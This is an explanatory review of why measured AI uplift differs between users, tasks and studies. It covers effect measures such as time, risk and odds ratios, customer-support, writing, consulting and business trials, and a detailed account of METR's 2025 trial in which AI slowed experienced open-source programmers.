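# Why measured AI uplift varies across users, and what this means for dangerous-capability evaluations

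## What uplift is and how it is measured

Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes a person's performance, compared with a stated alternative such as internet access alone. The change can be negative, and some researchers avoid the word "uplift" because it implies improvement. Economists measure uplift to find out whether AI makes workers more productive. Safety researchers measure it because a model that helps an untrained person do difficult work in biology or computing may also help that person do serious harm. Several AI developers have said they will apply stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Uplift studies supply some of the evidence on whether a model has reached one.

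Careful studies have produced very different figures for uplift. In what follows, novices have no training in the domain tested and experts have professional training in it; neither term refers to skill with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed novices through eight weeks in a laboratory and found no clear effect: 5.2% of those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a fourfold gain in accuracy when novices used AI for biology problems on a computer. All three studies collected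 their data in 2025 with models of roughly the same generation, so newer AI does not explain the differences.

### The comparison behind every figure

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to have AI or not. They can then credit the difference in results to the AI, rather than to keener people choosing to use it. Becker and colleagues randomised tasks, so each programmer worked with AI on some and without it on others. Hong and colleagues randomised people, assigning 77 to AI plus the internet and 76 to the internet alone.

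The baseline is how well the comparison group does without the AI being tested. Every uplift figure is relative to it, and researchers have considerable freedom in choosing it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials and found that some allow the comparison group only basic internet search, while others give it human experts or rival software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant. A trial of Copilot therefore measures what it adds to autocomplete.

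It is also hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. Becker and colleagues left search engines available, although some of these use AI. Zhang and colleagues had their comparison group switch Google to its plain web results, which omit AI summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots on the study laptops and network. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns that people in the comparison group may use commercial AI tools after hours, whereas patients in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug outside the trial. If the AI helps, this improves the comparison group's results and shrinks the measured uplift.

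A study has to specify the AI side of the comparison just as carefully. People use a model through scaffolding, which is the software around it, such as tools, memory, file access and agent loops, that lets it act on a task. Becker's programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor whose AI agent can search and edit files, run commands and correct its own errors. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, whether through prompting, scaffolding, training or the skill of the user. Ordinary use may fall well short of that. Becker and colleagues note that Cursor users rarely get more than a few thousand tokens (fragments of words) from the model at a time, and that a method that uses more tokens, such as running many attempts in parallel and having another model pick the best, might have helped them more.

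An AI-alone score is the model's score on the same task with no person steering it. It gives some idea of how much of the model's ability the users did not use, but it does not measure uplift, which compares people with the model to people without it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices who had access to them.

### Time, success and odds

When everyone finishes the task, the natural measure is the time ratio, which is the time taken with AI divided by the time taken without it. A ratio below 1 means the work was faster with AI. Relative speed is the reciprocal of the time ratio, so the percentage changes in time and speed differ. A programmer who takes 19% more time with AI has a time ratio of 1.19 and works at 1/1.19, or 0.84 times, the former speed, a loss of 16%. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the slowdown trial, later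 estimated that ten of the same programmers took 18% less time with AI, which is a time ratio of 0.82 and 1.22 times the speed, though it considers that measurement unreliable.

The difference between the percentage of time saved and the percentage increase in speed widens as effects grow. Cutting the time by 50% doubles the speed, and cutting it by 80% makes the work five times as fast. The literature uses these terms loosely. Becker and colleagues concede in a footnote that their use of "speedup" is a mild abuse of language, since the word refers to a rate and their percentages describe time.

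On many tasks, most people never finish, so researchers compare success rates instead of finishing times. They usually report the risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. (The name comes from medicine, where the event counted is usually a bad one.) A risk ratio is hard to interpret without the baseline, the success rate without AI. A ratio of 1.4 means two more successes per hundred people if the baseline is 5%, but twenty more if it is 50%. At a baseline of 80%, a ratio of 1.4 is impossible because the success rate with AI would have to exceed 100%. A study with an easy task therefore cannot find a large risk ratio, however good the AI is.

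Some papers report an odds ratio instead. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a 50% success rate has odds of 1 and a 70% success rate has odds of 2.33. The odds ratio between them is 2.33, although the risk ratio is only 1.4. For rare successes the two nearly agree: going from 5% to 7% gives an odds ratio of 1.43. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, a guide for health researchers, works through a real trial in which a subsidy raised the share of feverish people who got a malaria test from 51% to 73.8%. The risk ratio was 1.45 and the odds ratio 2.7, and a reader who took the odds ratio for a risk ratio would badly overrate the subsidy. *A review of risk concepts and models*, a survey of methods for predicting strokes, includes the usual conversion:

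risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 + baseline × (odds ratio − 1))

For the malaria figures, converting the odds ratio to a risk ratio gives 2.7 ÷ (1 + 0.51 × 1.7), or 1.45 again. The difference between the two ratios matters for the fourfold gain in biology because Zhang and colleagues report an odds-ratio interval beside their 4.16, while their accuracies of about 5% and just over 17% give a risk ratio nearer 3.4.

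No formula converts a time ratio into a risk ratio, because how much extra speed raises the success rate depends on the deadline. Halving the time a job takes raises the success rate a lot if most people were running out of time, but not at all if everyone had time to spare. Pass-or-fail scoring also ignores partial progress. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues on similar grounds that uplift is not well defined as a single yes-or-no question, and that a good study should measure success at several points along a procedure and record how people used the AI.

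### One AI, two tasks, several answers

Even when a study measures a single outcome accurately, the uplift it reports can depend on how the results are averaged. Suppose AI cuts task A from 10 hours to 5 and lengthens task B from 1 hour to 1.5. Total time falls by 41%, but the average of the two percentage changes is zero.

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time ratio | Speed relative to no AI |
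|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Task B | 1 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 11 | 6.5 | 0.59 | 1.69 |

Total time falls by 41% with AI. The average of the two time ratios is (0.50 + 1.50) ÷ 2 = 1, which implies no change. Averaging the two relative speeds instead gives 1.33, an apparent speed gain of a third. The geometric mean of the time ratios is √(0.50 × 1.50) ≈ 0.87, or 13% less time.

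An employer who pays by the hour should care about total time, which depends mostly on the long task. The geometric mean gives each task equal weight. It also gives the same answer whether one starts from times or from speeds, because a halving and a doubling cancel out. The plain average of ratios lacks that property and is hard to defend. Statisticians usually calculate the geometric mean using logarithms, and *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023) describes working with logarithms as the typical treatment for ratio measures.

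Becker and colleagues did this too, regressing the logarithm of each task's completion time on whether they had allowed AI and adjusting for the programmer's own forecast of how long the task would take without it. The result matches a ratio of average times only if AI leaves the unexplained variation in log times unchanged. The two measures differ in the two-task example, where AI helps on the long task and hurts on the short one. As a check, Becker and colleagues also computed the simple ratio of average times and got a similar result.

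The example holds the list of tasks fixed. In practice, people who have AI take on different work, which can substantially change the measured uplift. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but does not speed up the documents. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. But the engineer still works eight hours and now produces four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%.

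The gain in value is between the other two figures. It is 41% if value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which gives more value to a balance of the two. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the three figures are further apart, at 67%, 124% and 200%. METR defines the old-task measure in a companion paper as total time without AI divided by total time with it, which is the 1.69 in the bottom row of the table.

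METR adds that this ordering assumes people know where AI helps them and divide their time accordingly. Surveys of what people do with AI tend to give results closer to the new-task figure, since they include tasks that people took on only because AI made them easy and may not have valued much.

### Chance differences and varying effects

Two studies can disagree because the true uplift differs between them or because of chance in who and what they sampled. In the laboratory trial, 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the main sequence, a risk ratio of 0.79. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, a small gain. Hong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This is roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, so AI might have cut completions by three quarters or more than doubled them.

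A varying effect is a real difference in uplift between people, tasks or settings. It is much harder to detect than it seems, because measured uplift also varies by chance. If we ranked Becker's sixteen programmers by how much AI seemed to speed each of them up, someone would come top even if AI had the same effect on all sixteen.

Nobody can observe one person's uplift directly. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) sets out the standard notation, in which each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and the individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Having the same person do the task both ways does not solve it, because whatever the person learned on the first attempt carries over to the second. Randomisation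 yields the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in the trial but leaves the individual effects unknown.

The same average effect can result from very different individual effects. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) describes a doctor who expected a drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points, say from 30% to 55%. Among 1,000 patients, that could mean that 300 would live either way, 450 would die either way and the drug would save 250. It could also mean that the drug would save 350 and kill 100. Similarly, suppose that in a trial AI raises the share of people who complete a task from 30% to 55%. The same two success rates could mean that AI helped a quarter of participants and made no difference to the rest, or that it helped more than a quarter and led others to make mistakes they would not have made alone.

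Researchers can compare average uplift between groups defined in advance, such as people with and without experience of AI. This takes many participants because, when a trial splits evenly into two groups, the difference between their uplifts has twice the standard error of the overall average. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times the sample needed to detect that effect, the multiple that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends planning for. A difference half that size takes sixteen times the sample, the figure Gelman and colleagues give. Few uplift trials are close to large enough, so a report of no difference between groups is often weak evidence that none exists.

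### Four candidate explanations

Results could vary because of the task, the user, the tools or the measurement. AI may be better at answering a question than at guiding physical work or navigating a million lines of unfamiliar code. Users can differ in domain training and in skill with AI, and someone with one may lack the other. A chat window and an agent that edits files could provide different uplift even when both use the same model. Measured uplift can also depend on the choice of outcome, baseline and average, and on selection effects, the biases that arise because the people or tasks that enter a study differ from those that don't.

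The programming trial differs from the two biology studies on all four counts. Becker and colleagues timed experts using a code editor on projects they had known for years, whereas both biology teams gave novices a choice of several chatbots and scored what they got right or completed. The two biology studies are more alike, but one took place at a laboratory bench over eight weeks and the other on a computer in sessions of up to thirteen hours.

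## Early trials in offices and software firms: who gained most

Early studies of generative AI at work found that uplift varied widely between users, and most found that the least skilled gained the most. Earlier waves of computing had mainly helped skilled and educated workers, so the finding suggested that AI might narrow gaps that older technology had widened. Later trials have confirmed the pattern for some kinds of work and found the opposite for others.

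### How AI helped the weakest most

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied customer-support agents at a large American software company. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model followed their chats with customers and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The first version reported that agents with the assistant solved 14% more problems per hour on average, and novice and low-skilled agents solved 34% more. The version published in 2025 covers 5,172 agents and reports an average gain of 15%.

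The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, and managers chose who got it first, so this was not a randomised trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the change in each agent's results with the change among agents who did not yet have the assistant. The estimated gain was 24% when they allowed only for the month and the office, but fell to 15%, or 0.3 more problems solved per hour on a base of about two, when they also compared agents with their own earlier records and allowed for their growing experience.

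The researchers ranked agents' skill by their speed, success rate and customer satisfaction before the assistant was introduced. The lowest fifth solved 36% more problems per hour with it. The top fifth solved no more than before, and their success rate and customer ratings slipped slightly. Less experienced agents also gained more. New agents who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

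Some of this could be regression to the mean, since agents tend to improve after a few bad months and fall back after a few good ones even without an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the raw results that the best third of agents did not fall back after the assistant arrived.

A more likely explanation is that the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents. Its developer trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. Once they had it, weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. When technical failures cut off the suggestions, agents who had used the assistant for several months still finished chats faster than they had before it arrived, especially if they had followed its advice closely. Such failures were rare and the estimates are noisy, but they suggest that some of the improvement came from learning.

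In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) found a similar narrowing that did not depend on learning. They paid 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, to do two short writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email. A random half could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for the second task. Those with access took 40% less time than the control group, and graders who did not know who had used AI marked their work 18% higher.

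In the control group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41. Among people given ChatGPT for the second task, the correlation was 0.14. Those who had scored low on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, while those who had scored high did not improve. Both groups saved about ten minutes.

Weaker writers gained more because most people with ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, and their marks were no better than those for raw ChatGPT output. When people submit the AI's work unchanged, the gain in quality is the difference between the AI's score and the score they would have earned alone. If ChatGPT's press release earns a 5, a writer who would have earned a 3 gains two points and a writer who would have earned a 5 gains none.

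The tasks made this easy because each fitted into a short prompt and called for fairly generic writing that didn't require inside knowledge of a company or precise facts. Noy and Zhang list these features as limitations and expect smaller productivity gains in real jobs.

### A task chosen to defeat GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) tested AI on both work it did well and work it did badly. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of a model's ability, where two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. The study first circulated in September 2023 and used GPT-4, then the most capable model available. It randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it.

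About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks about designing and marketing a new shoe. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could handle these tasks from simple prompts. Consultants with AI completed 12% more of the tasks, took 25% less time to reach the last one and produced work that graders scored about 32% higher.

The consultants who scored in the bottom half on a first task, which everyone did without AI, again gained most. This evidence is weaker than the writing trial's because it compares AI users' scores on the first and second tasks and leaves out the control group. Regression to the mean could therefore account for part of the difference.

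The other consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential. The researchers built the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone just pasted in the materials. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the prompting advice. The paper's abstract gives the combined loss for the two GPT-4 groups as 19%, but it is 19 percentage points, or a risk ratio of about 0.77.

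AI users also wrote more persuasively. Graders who did not know the right answer rated AI users' recommendations as more coherent, including the wrong ones. A manager who judged the work by how well it read would have concluded that AI had helped.

The researchers chose this one task because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it, so the result shows that AI can make skilled people worse at familiar work, but not how often this happens. It also doesn't show which tasks current models fail at. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model may be able to do any given task that earlier models could not.

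The finding about prompting advice may stay relevant for longer. The advice raised scores on the shoe tasks from 5.68 to 5.86 out of ten. It also seems to have lowered accuracy on the brand case, though that difference is only weakly significant. Training people to use AI may lead them to rely on it more, which helps only where the AI is right.

### When users must choose which advice to follow

A trial in Kenya found that AI widened the gap between strong and weak performers. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses, from fast-food joints to poultry farms. About half of the owners were randomly given a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, which they could ask anything. The others received a standard business guide. Only one owner later mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business.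 The researchers combined the revenue and profit that owners reported over the next two months into a single index.

On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on performance. The estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results are spread), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But the adviser reduced performance by 0.09 standard deviations, or about 8%, among businesses that had been performing below the median, and raised it by 0.19, or about 15%, among the rest.

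The loss is better established than the gain. If AI had no effect, a loss at least this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and a gain at least this large 7% of the time. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and concludes only that stronger businesses "may have benefited by over 15%".

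Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a model to tell the two groups apart by their messages, and it did no better than chance. The advice came to nearly two dozen suggestions per owner, and the groups differed in which ones they chose. Weaker owners tended to choose generic steps such as lowering prices and advertising more, which reduce profit unless they bring in enough new customers. Among weaker owners without AI, 39% mentioned generic steps like these, and access to AI raised this by 12 percentage points. Stronger owners chose changes that suited their own business. One began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a different source of power for blackouts.

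*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the split comes from judgement, because when a problem is broad and vague, the value of AI advice depends on the user's ability to pick out what fits. This is plausible, but the trial divided owners by past revenue and profit rather than by any test of judgement. Stronger businesses may also have had more cash to act on a good idea. The researchers planned the comparison of strong and weak businesses in advance, but their analysis of what owners wrote was exploratory.

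The Kenyan result is compatible with the customer support result. Support agents receive suggestions from a system trained on good answers to similar questions, so accepting them is usually safe. Agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained close to 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest. Business owners receive a mix of good and bad advice based only on what they have typed, and following the bad advice costs them money. AI can therefore make up for missing expertise when its output is good enough to use directly, but users need their own expertise when they have to sort good advice from bad.

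### Later tests of the skill pattern

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) qualified the original belief, concluding that less-skilled users gain most on well-defined tasks, while higher-skilled users tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended.

A trial from August 2026 supports the first half of that conclusion. The economist David Autor had suggested that AI could let people with little formal training do work that used to require a long education. To test this, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina and gave a random selection a GPT-based assistant for a business problem. Without AI, people with post-secondary education outperformed those with a high-school education by 0.55 standard deviations. With AI, the gap was 75% smaller, at 0.14. But everyone worked on the same problem, so unlike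 the Kenyan owners, participants didn't have to decide what to work on.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also studied customer support, in a large randomised trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The assistant diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Alibaba developed it in 2023 using its Qwen models, so this recent trial tested older technology. On average, support agents with AI finished chats faster and received higher ratings. The trial found no significant change in how often customers came back with the same problem within three days.

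Agents with low ratings before the trial gained most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell with AI and more customers came back for further help. Regression to the mean cannot easily explain this, because it would affect top agents with and without the assistant alike. The small decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw among the best agents in their study therefore seems less likely to be due to chance. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted a working routine. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and the best spent longer away from each chat when they used AI.

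These studies also define skill differently, using recent results at work, the mark on an earlier task, business income or education. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that even the weaker consultants would seem highly skilled in most other settings. None of the studies compares trained professionals with people who have no training in the field, so they offer only indirect evidence on how much AI helps a complete novice.

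### Programmers: one task or a count of many

Early programming trials reported gains from 21% to 56%, but on very different tasks and measures. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked software developers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot took 55.8% less time, a time ratio of 0.44. The task suited the AI well because a basic web server is a standard program with many published examples, and writing one requires little knowledge of any existing project. The measure rewarded speed and gave no credit for code that would be easy to maintain. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sell Copilot.

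Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, used a task closer to ordinary professional work. They gave 96 Google engineers a complex assignment typical of large companies, and found that three of Google's internal AI features cut the time spent on it by about 21%. This was still a single assignment set by researchers, and Paradis and colleagues caution that the result may not apply more broadly, or to tools other than those Google had in the summer of 2024.

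*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) measured output in real jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to a random subset of their developers. Among the 4,867 developers studied, those using AI completed 26% more tasks. The standard error of 10.3 percentage points implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%, so the size of the effect is uncertain even with this many developers.

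Counting completed tasks captures ordinary work better than a laboratory exercise does, but it gives a small fix the same weight as a major feature. The count also rises if developers split their work into smaller pieces or switch to tasks that AI makes easy, as METR's imaginary engineer did.

If developers work the same hours on the same kinds of task, the 21% cut in time per task at Google would let them complete 27% more tasks, which is close to the 26% increase in output at the three firms. By the same conversion, the web-server result would mean 126% more output. A likely reason for this much larger effect is that the web-server task was short and standard.

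The evidence on which programmers gained most is mixed. MIT Sloan reported that less experienced developers in the three firms were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. Some of their larger gain may reflect greater use. At Google, developers who spent more hours a day coding were faster with AI, which suggests the opposite, although hours spent coding are not the same as years of experience. None of the three studies timed experienced programmers on large projects they had known for years, the setting in which Becker and colleagues found a slowdown.

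## The 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers

METR's trial, published in July 2025, tested AI in that setting. Becker and colleagues wanted to time real work without letting AI change what counted as a task. The sixteen programmers expected AI to cut their time by about a quarter, but they took 19% longer with it.

### Real tasks, assigned at random

All sixteen contributed regularly to open-source software, whose code is public. Their projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. METR paid them $150 an hour.

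Each programmer listed work they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and tried to break larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, the researchers decided whether to allow AI on each task, nearly always by a simulated coin flip. The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it.

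When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool they liked or none. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR gave them subscriptions and a short live training session.

The programmers submitted their work to the project, where another developer usually reviewed it. They reported the time they spent working before the review and making corrections after it, excluding any wait for the reviewer. Because these projects have strict standards and the reported time included corrections, programmers could not easily save time by submitting worse code.

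### Why the raw gap was 34% and the estimate 19%

Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average than tasks without it, but the tasks assigned to AI were also slightly harder. Before the coin flips, the programmers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest. A difference this small could easily arise by chance, but it inflates the 34% figure.

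The regression that Becker and colleagues ran on log times corrects for this by holding the forecast fixed:

log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 if the researchers allowed AI on the task and 0 if they did not. The coefficient δ describes how closely actual times followed the forecasts. β is the average difference in log time between tasks with AI allowed and tasks without, given the same forecast, and e^β converts it into a time ratio. A β of about 0.17 gives the ratio of 1.19.

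Including the forecasts also makes the estimate more precise. The tasks ranged from minutes to hours, and without the forecasts this variation would hide much of the effect of AI. Adjusting for the forecasts does not introduce bias, because the programmers made them before anyone knew which tasks would have AI.

Luck accounts for only part of the difference between 34% and 19%. The raw figure comes from comparing ordinary averages, which a few very long tasks can pull up, whereas the regression in effect compares geometric means. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, kept the ordinary averages but adjusted for the forecasts, and got 24%.

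The 95% confidence interval around the 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the data fit anything from almost no slowdown to a large one. When the effect is estimated separately for each programmer, three quarters of them were slower with AI. But each completed only about fifteen tasks, so chance could explain much of the variation between them.

### What programmers and forecasters expected

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result. It told them about the trial's design, the projects and the programmers' experience with AI, and offered most of the forecasters up to $50 for an accurate answer. Both groups' predictions were further off than the programmers' own.

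| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% |
| Machine-learning specialists' prediction | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The programmers were fairly good at judging how long a task would take. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was about 0.6, with and without AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help. It did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. But they misjudged AI's overall effect, and doing the work barely corrected their estimates. Afterwards they were still about 40 percentage points too optimistic.

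In explaining how it chose to present the trial, METR (2025) describes this misjudgement as better supported than the slowdown itself. The lower end of the confidence interval, 2% more time, is close to no effect but still far from a 20% saving. Even if AI had made no difference, the programmers would have been wrong by 20 percentage points. METR considered a chart title that mentioned only the overestimate, but decided this would give too little weight to the slowdown it had measured.

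People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In the early Copilot trial with the web server, participants believed they had gained about 35% when the measured saving was 56%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Overestimates may be more common. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, found the most positive results in studies of perceived productivity, and considerably more neutral and negative results in studies with objective measures.

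The review points out that perceived and measured productivity may be different things. Someone who says AI made them more productive may mean that the work was easier, and some of METR's programmers did find that working with AI took less effort. But this cannot fully explain their error, because METR's exit survey asked specifically how AI had changed the time they took. Surveys of users are therefore a poor substitute for a comparison group. A survey alone would have suggested that AI saved these programmers a sizeable amount of time, when the trial found that it slowed them down.

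### Where the time went

The programmers usually recorded their screens. METR had people label what the programmers were doing in 143 hours of video, 29% of all the time worked, at a resolution of about ten seconds. It then dropped recordings that were faulty, showed cheating or disagreed with the reported time by more than 20%, which left 84 hours from 74 tasks.

With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for the model and reviewed its output. Reviewing and cleaning up output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. They were also idle a somewhat larger share of the time. Newman (2025) suggests in *Not So Fast* that waiting for the AI may have broken their concentration.

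Newman also notes that these shares make AI look more helpful than it was, because the tasks with AI took longer. If a programmer spends 40% of a 100-minute task writing code without AI and 35% of a 119-minute task writing code with it, the share falls but the coding time rises from 40 minutes to about 42.

Newman reports that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the sample of labelled recordings. The labellers started with the shorter videos so that they could finish more of them.

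### Five explanations with some support

In the first version of the paper, Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found some support for five and evidence against six, and could not settle the other nine. The current version adds one more unsettled explanation, so some accounts give the total as 21.

One supported explanation is that the programmers were too optimistic about the AI. Its use was optional, so if they had noticed it slowing them down, they could have stopped and lost little time. They kept using it because they thought it was saving them time. This helps explain why the slowdown persisted, but optimism alone would not make the AI slow to work with.

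Another explanation is that the programmers knew their code so well. Before tasks in the second half of the study, they rated their experience with that type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them more on familiar tasks and on tasks where they expected to look up little. One programmer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when code changes, thought a task involving them would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said of a specialised part of the code that he maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."

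AI can save little time for programmers who know the code well, because someone who already knows which lines to change works quickly without help. Reading and correcting AI's suggestions can easily take longer than writing the change. This is consistent with the customer-support studies, where the best agents gained little or nothing.

The projects were also large and complex. Programmers reported that the AI struggled to edit very large files and made unwanted changes in other parts of the code, which they had to find and remove. This evidence comes from their reports, not from a comparison of large and small projects. Becker and colleagues also point out that the earlier trials that found large gains used simpler, newer code.

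The AI's output was often not good enough to use. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions they got from Cursor, and they spent time asking for, waiting for and checking even the ones they rejected. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code himself.

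The last supported explanation is that much of what the programmers knew about their projects was not written down. One programmer described a line of code that looked unnecessary but had to stay because older data depended on it. This information was not available to the model, and the programmer found such things hard to explain in a prompt. Another compared the AI to a new contributor who puts changes in the wrong place.

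Becker and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that autonomous agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution on several of the same projects. But the agents typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's formatting rules. Scoring the agents only on whether their code worked would have missed these problems, which a programmer would still have to fix on a project with such requirements.

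The trial cannot show how much each explanation contributed. Familiarity, project size and unwritten knowledge tend to go together, since people build up such knowledge by working for years on a large project. The comparisons between groups of tasks also had too little statistical power. The confidence interval for the overall effect is 37 percentage points wide, and estimates for parts of the sample are even less certain. Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative and warn against relying on any single piece of it. The result for familiar tasks is plausible and fits what the programmers said, but confirming it would require a larger trial.

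### Explanations left open and explanations ruled unlikely

Weak elicitation is one explanation that the trial did not rule out. The programmers used Cursor's agent in 55% of the tasks where they could use AI and its chat in 48%, so they often had the best scaffolding the editor then offered. They used little computation per task, but this would not explain why METR's result differed from those of earlier trials that found gains, because programmers in those trials also used little.

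The programmers may have done more work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time with it, although a difference this large could arise by chance about one time in six. More code can mean extra features and tests, or the same features written at greater length. But programmers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work caused the slowdown.

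Some programmers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests they found some benefit in it. Others said taking part led them to use AI more than was sensible, but AI also slowed those who reported using it normally. Hourly pay gave no one a reason to rush, though this applied equally to tasks with and without AI.

AI might also have lowered code quality. Corrections after review took 15 minutes on average with AI and 9 minutes without it, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers saw no obvious decline when they read the code. They also couldn't rule out that programmers did the tasks without AI when they had more energy, or that keen AI users had declined to take part because they would have to do half their work without it. Such a selection effect became a much larger problem in METR's next study.

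The evidence against other explanations is stronger. Programmers who used much the same editor with and without AI were 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor is unlikely to have caused the slowdown. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden. Programmers used AI in about 84% of the recordings where it was allowed, and the models they chose were among the best then available.

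Unfinished work also made little difference. The programmers failed to complete seven tasks in the no-AI group and six in the AI group, and the slowdown was 21% among programmers who completed all their tasks. Measured by the length of the screen recordings, the slowdown was 25%, compared with 24% from the reported times for the same tasks. For the few tasks that no one had reviewed by the end of the study, the researchers estimated the time spent on corrections. Even when they assumed an extra hour for every such task without AI and none for those with it, the slowdown was 14%.

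The programmers knew whether they had AI, which is unavoidable in this kind of trial. They might have worked harder without it to prove they could outperform it. Newman argues that this extra effort would probably fade as the novelty wore off, and the slowdown showed no sign of fading.

### Were the programmers too new to Cursor?

The most common objection is that the participants had not yet learned to use Cursor. Almost all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, most for tens to hundreds of hours, but 56% had never used Cursor before the trial. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI tools, argued on his blog that getting a large benefit from AI takes much more practice than people expect. On this view, the trial measured programmers while they were still learning, when changing how they worked was bound to slow them down.

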